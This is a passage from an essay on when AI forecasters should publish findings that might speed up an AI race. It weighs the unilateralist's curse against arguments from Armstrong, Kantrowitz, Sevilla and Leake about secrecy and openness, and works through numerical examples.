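- AI companies know most about how a rival would react. But they have commercial reasons to hide their methods, and may want to hide evidence that would lead governments to restrict them.
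- The public has to live with the consequences, but it can't judge a particular finding without seeing it, at which point there is nothing left to decide.

Anthropic had a veto in METR's study of the company. A vote among everyone able to publish would have been no fairer if Anthropic's staff outnumbered METR's visiting researchers among those with the unredacted evidence, because employees would then have decided what the public learned about their own company.

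Outsiders can be useful without being well informed. If nine outsiders had no stake in the earlier finding worth +1 but made errors twice as large as the usual forecaster's, a majority of them would approve disclosure 89% of the time, compared with 3% for the officials. They would wrongly approve a finding worth −1 only 11% of the time. These figures assume that the outsiders' errors are independent, which is optimistic if they get their information from the same sources.

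A forecaster could ask such a panel about a hypothetical finding before she has a result. She could also show the finding to someone without a stake, such as an independent reviewer, on the public's behalf. Both options are better than polling only those who would suffer from disclosure, though neither gives the public a vote.

Secrecy can also give more power to those with access to the information. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) warns that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how far publishing AI research helps attackers and defenders. It does not count other benefits of publishing, such as greater civilian control of science, and therefore says its framework should be only one input to a decision about publication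 norms. Similarly, a forecaster who asks only whether her chart will speed up a race has estimated only part of V.

Ellsberg's example is easy to abuse, since any leaker can imagine that the public would be grateful. Paul Christiano's appeal to what most safety researchers would want had the same problem, to a lesser degree. It helps to ask what the people who stayed silent would lose if the finding came out. If the answer is money, power or their reputation, their silence is weak evidence about V. If ten independent forecasters have nothing to hide and would gain attention by publishing, their silence is a much better reason for an eleventh to hold back.

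### What existing institutions already do

Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society often manages the problem without anyone having to reason about it. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, and with so many cities, the theory suggests that one would try. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen over the world's objections, because countries have learned to settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, in which they also share information about costs and benefits.

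Markets, courts and universities can even benefit from biased individuals. Most entrepreneurs have ideas that the majority thinks are worthless, and the majority is usually right. The curse gives each of them good reason to think they will probably fail, but discouraging them all would be a mistake, since a market society needs people to keep trying.

Readers are better off with ten bold forecasts to compare than with one that nobody could object to, even if most of the ten are wrong. Critics and later data can expose the bad ones, though neither can undo the harm of publishing an accurate forecast that should have stayed private.

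Forecasts only partly meet Armstrong's three conditions for taking the curse seriously, which are rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies.

His example of a rare disaster is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When challenged, the researchers relied on safeguards designed for ordinary research, such as internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities. The most likely harm from an ordinary forecast is some extra investment or haste, which is far less serious than an escaped virus. But the forecast might also slightly hasten a disaster that could be extreme, and people disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is. Forecasters who ask only like-minded colleagues for review repeat the flu researchers' mistake.

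Weak regulation is the condition that most clearly applies to publishing AI forecasts. Armstrong argues that the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care because governments in the 1920s had little ability to catch harmful pollution. Nobody checks whether a trend line drawn from public data is safe to post. Findings from inside AI companies are reviewed, but the company usually controls the review.

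Armstrong worries most about new technologies when nobody can quickly fix a problem through regulation, for instance after a large company has given a harmful but popular product to huge numbers of people. A popular chart is just as hard to withdraw, though it goes out of date sooner.

Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future AI, as opposed to the AI of the time, met all three conditions. He was writing about the technology, and not every article about it necessarily meets them. A new measurement from inside a leading company comes fairly close, but there is little reason for special caution about another recalculation of a public trend.

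### Forecasts that nobody can criticise

An unpublished forecast can still influence what a safety team researches and what a funder supports. If the forecast is wrong, both will make the same mistake, and outsiders who might have caught the error will never see it. Outsiders did find errors in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, which was published.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that secrecy also harms the people who practise it. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* reviews his 1989 essay on secret technology projects, which argued that insiders can't call in outside experts to settle a dispute, so they tend to settle it by politics, choosing whatever flatters the people in charge. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption. An organisation that used to be open can do well in secret for a while, as the Manhattan Project did, because it still has its old habits, but those habits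 later decay and the secrecy prevents anyone from noticing.

Kantrowitz gave little evidence that secrecy makes organisations steadily decay, as the review points out. Private companies develop most of their products in secret without falling apart. A commenter added that the US National Security Agency probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before it appeared in public research, and that similar organisations have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. The claim is therefore doubtful, but even this commenter accepted that secrecy has drawbacks, and preferred to share information in whatever way helps good actors most, which often means publishing it.

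People had already argued about secrecy around AI timelines. In a 2019 online exchange, one writer claimed that fears about AI arriving soon, and the secrecy that went with them, were based more on scary stories than on evidence. The writer was willing to keep technical details secret but not strategy, arguing that people do stupid things because they have bad beliefs about strategy, so better public beliefs should usually help.

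A second participant disagreed. If somebody expects AI soon because two technologies will fit together well, explaining this may lead a reader to combine them. A partial explanation can also mislead, since someone who has five reasons for keeping a discussion private but can safely mention only three will give an explanation that seems complete but isn't.

Another participant noted that this puts an honest person in an awkward position. If she can't explain the danger without revealing it, outsiders must either trust her or suspect her of protecting her own status. If they punish every unexplained secret, she has to either reveal information she thinks is dangerous or harm her reputation. The first writer replied that she can still describe a historical or hypothetical case, or show the information to somebody both sides trust, who can then vouch that the danger is real. A person who refused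 all of these would deserve some suspicion.

The most useful suggestion was to publish the probability distribution and the safe part of the reasoning, and to state how much of the forecast rests on reasons the forecaster won't share. Suppose public evidence suggests a 25% chance of some AI milestone by 2030, but a forecaster says 60%. Her private reasons raised the odds from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. Readers can check the 25% and decide how far to trust her on the rest. If they give her private reasons half weight, they multiply the odds by the square root of 4.5 and get 41%.

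This would preserve much of the benefit of criticism. The participant who suggested it thought that secrecy makes safety researchers more likely to be wrong, wastes their time working out one another's arguments, makes coordination harder and reduces the field's credibility with other AI researchers. A published distribution helps with all of these problems, though less than the full argument would. METR did something similar when it published its main conclusions about Anthropic and marked what it had to leave out.

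Publishing a date while withholding the reasoning behind it protects a technical insight, but it doesn't help if the date itself might speed up a race. A forecaster who announces a surprisingly early date and refuses to explain it may also lead rivals to suspect that there is something to look for. A participant recalled that the United States had justified the Space Shuttle with plainly unrealistic savings, so the Soviets assumed that it had a secret purpose and built a copy.

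The participant who made the suggestion also argued that mistaken ideas are safer to share, because a wrong insight won't help anybody build AI. That is true of technical insights, but a forecast that gets the date wrong can still frighten a company into cutting corners.

Too much deference can harm a forecast while it is still being formed. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* pointed out that agreement means more when people reached it independently. If 90% of a population gets its opinion from the same guru and the other 10% follow many different gurus, agreement among the 10% may be better evidence. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For a forecaster, however, sharing her thinking is the action in question. She can form her own view without asking anyone and argue openly about when publishing does harm, but posting a sensitive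 chart counts as acting.

### Too much caution or too little

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in 2022 that people working on AI safety had become too cautious. He doubted that public discussion of scaling would make large companies invest much more in AI, because they already had huge incentives to do so, but he thought people who cared about safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who studied the subject full time. He still thought forecasters should consider how their work might do harm.

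In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024), a co-founder of the AI alignment research group Orthogonal, took nearly the opposite view. Leake argued that almost any idea about AI could be dangerous to spread, because far more people are trying to build superhuman AI than to make it safe. Leake therefore urged researchers to share ideas privately with trusted colleagues or keep them to themselves. Leake thought this applied even to ideas that are already public, since repeating them draws more attention to them.

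Critics of the post challenged the arithmetic. One assumed that at least ten times as many people worked on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that both groups were equally skilled. Then even if every safety researcher moved to capabilities work, AI would advance less than 10% faster. The critic also supposed that if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own work would slow by half. Publishing could hardly speed up AI more than moving to capabilities work would, so on these figures secrecy would slow safety research much more than it would slow capabilities.

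The weak point is the assumption of equal skill. Another commenter gave the example of training language models on human ratings, which grew out of safety research and helped OpenAI turn an erratic text predictor into a popular product. One such discovery could outweigh many harmless papers. But this argument applies to methods, which forecasts seldom contain.

Leake also thought, while stressing the uncertainty, that when people learn how powerful AI is, the harm from those who decide to build it outweighs the benefit from those who become afraid of it. One sufficiently capable builder could cause a catastrophe, and those who were afraid would struggle to stop every builder. If nobody informs the public, the knowledge stays mostly with people who worked it out for themselves and may be more careful with it.

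This plan looks impractical now, whatever its merits in 2024. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were warning the public themselves, and investors knew that AI was powerful. For the same reason, Sevilla's claim that companies need no further encouragement is probably stronger than when he made it. General forecasts may now do less harm and less good, since builders and the public learn less from them. Neither argument settles what to do about a company's internal measurements, which could still be useful to a rival.

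The disagreement is also narrower than Leake's title suggests. In reply to critics, Leake agreed that people should publish when the benefits outweigh the harm. Leake said the aim was to get people to weigh the two at all, because many overestimated the benefits or never considered the harm.

Neither position depends on the unilateralist's curse. Sevilla and Leake each estimate V directly for a whole class of publications, and they would disagree just as much if only one person could publish. A forecaster can't use the curse to decide which of them is right, only to decide how much to trust her own answer when other people have the same finding.

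### What the argument proves

The mathematics shows that a forecaster should discount her estimate of V when she may be the most optimistic of several people able to publish. The discount justifies withholding her forecast only if it takes her estimate below zero, although people often treat the need for a discount as reason enough not to publish.

Suppose that two people have a finding, and one of them estimates V at +1.2. She should allow for ordinary error even if she were the only one with the finding, and this halves her estimate to +0.6. If she also supposes that her colleague applied the best threshold for two people and held back, it falls to about +0.26. That is less than a quarter of her original estimate, but it is still positive, so she should publish.

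Bostrom and colleagues claim only a "prima facie" case for their principle, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. They expect it to be decisive in some situations, where the curse is stronger than any pressure against acting alone. Someone who tells a forecaster to keep quiet because of the curse therefore needs to say roughly how many others have the finding and why she is likely to be the outlier, since otherwise the same argument would count against publishing anything.

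When V is clearly positive, the discount doesn't change the decision to publish. A forecaster who thinks the benefits are twenty times the costs easily passes the rough test for ten people, which requires a ratio of a little over five, provided she hasn't underestimated how wrong she might be. Silence from those with less to gain from the common good, such as a company protecting its methods, would not be a good reason to raise the threshold further.

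The curse also weakens when the forecasters who have the finding largely agree. If ten forecasters' errors had a standard deviation of only 0.25, at least one of them would publish a finding worth −1 in about one in 3,000 cases, compared with 82% of cases in the standard example. They could still agree because they all make the same mistake. That would be a reason to consult an outsider, but it wouldn't make the most optimistic forecaster more suspect than the others.

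A private threshold can do harm once people know that they agree. Suppose that five forecasters estimate V at +0.3, +0.5, +0.6, +0.8 and +0.9. All five are below the threshold of 1.13, so if the forecasters never talk, they will all withhold the finding. If they share their estimates, the average is +0.62 and their best joint guess of V, after allowing for error, is about +0.5, so they should publish. They should stop using the threshold at that point, because it is a substitute for knowing what the others think.

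Finally, withholding a finding that is already public does not keep it secret. Leake's objection that discussing it draws attention to it is sometimes right, since a famous analyst who reposts an obscure chart may bring it to a thousand times as many readers. But she should estimate the effect of the extra attention, which is often small and depends on who she is. If everyone who might be interested has already seen the chart, the curse gives her no reason to avoid discussing it.
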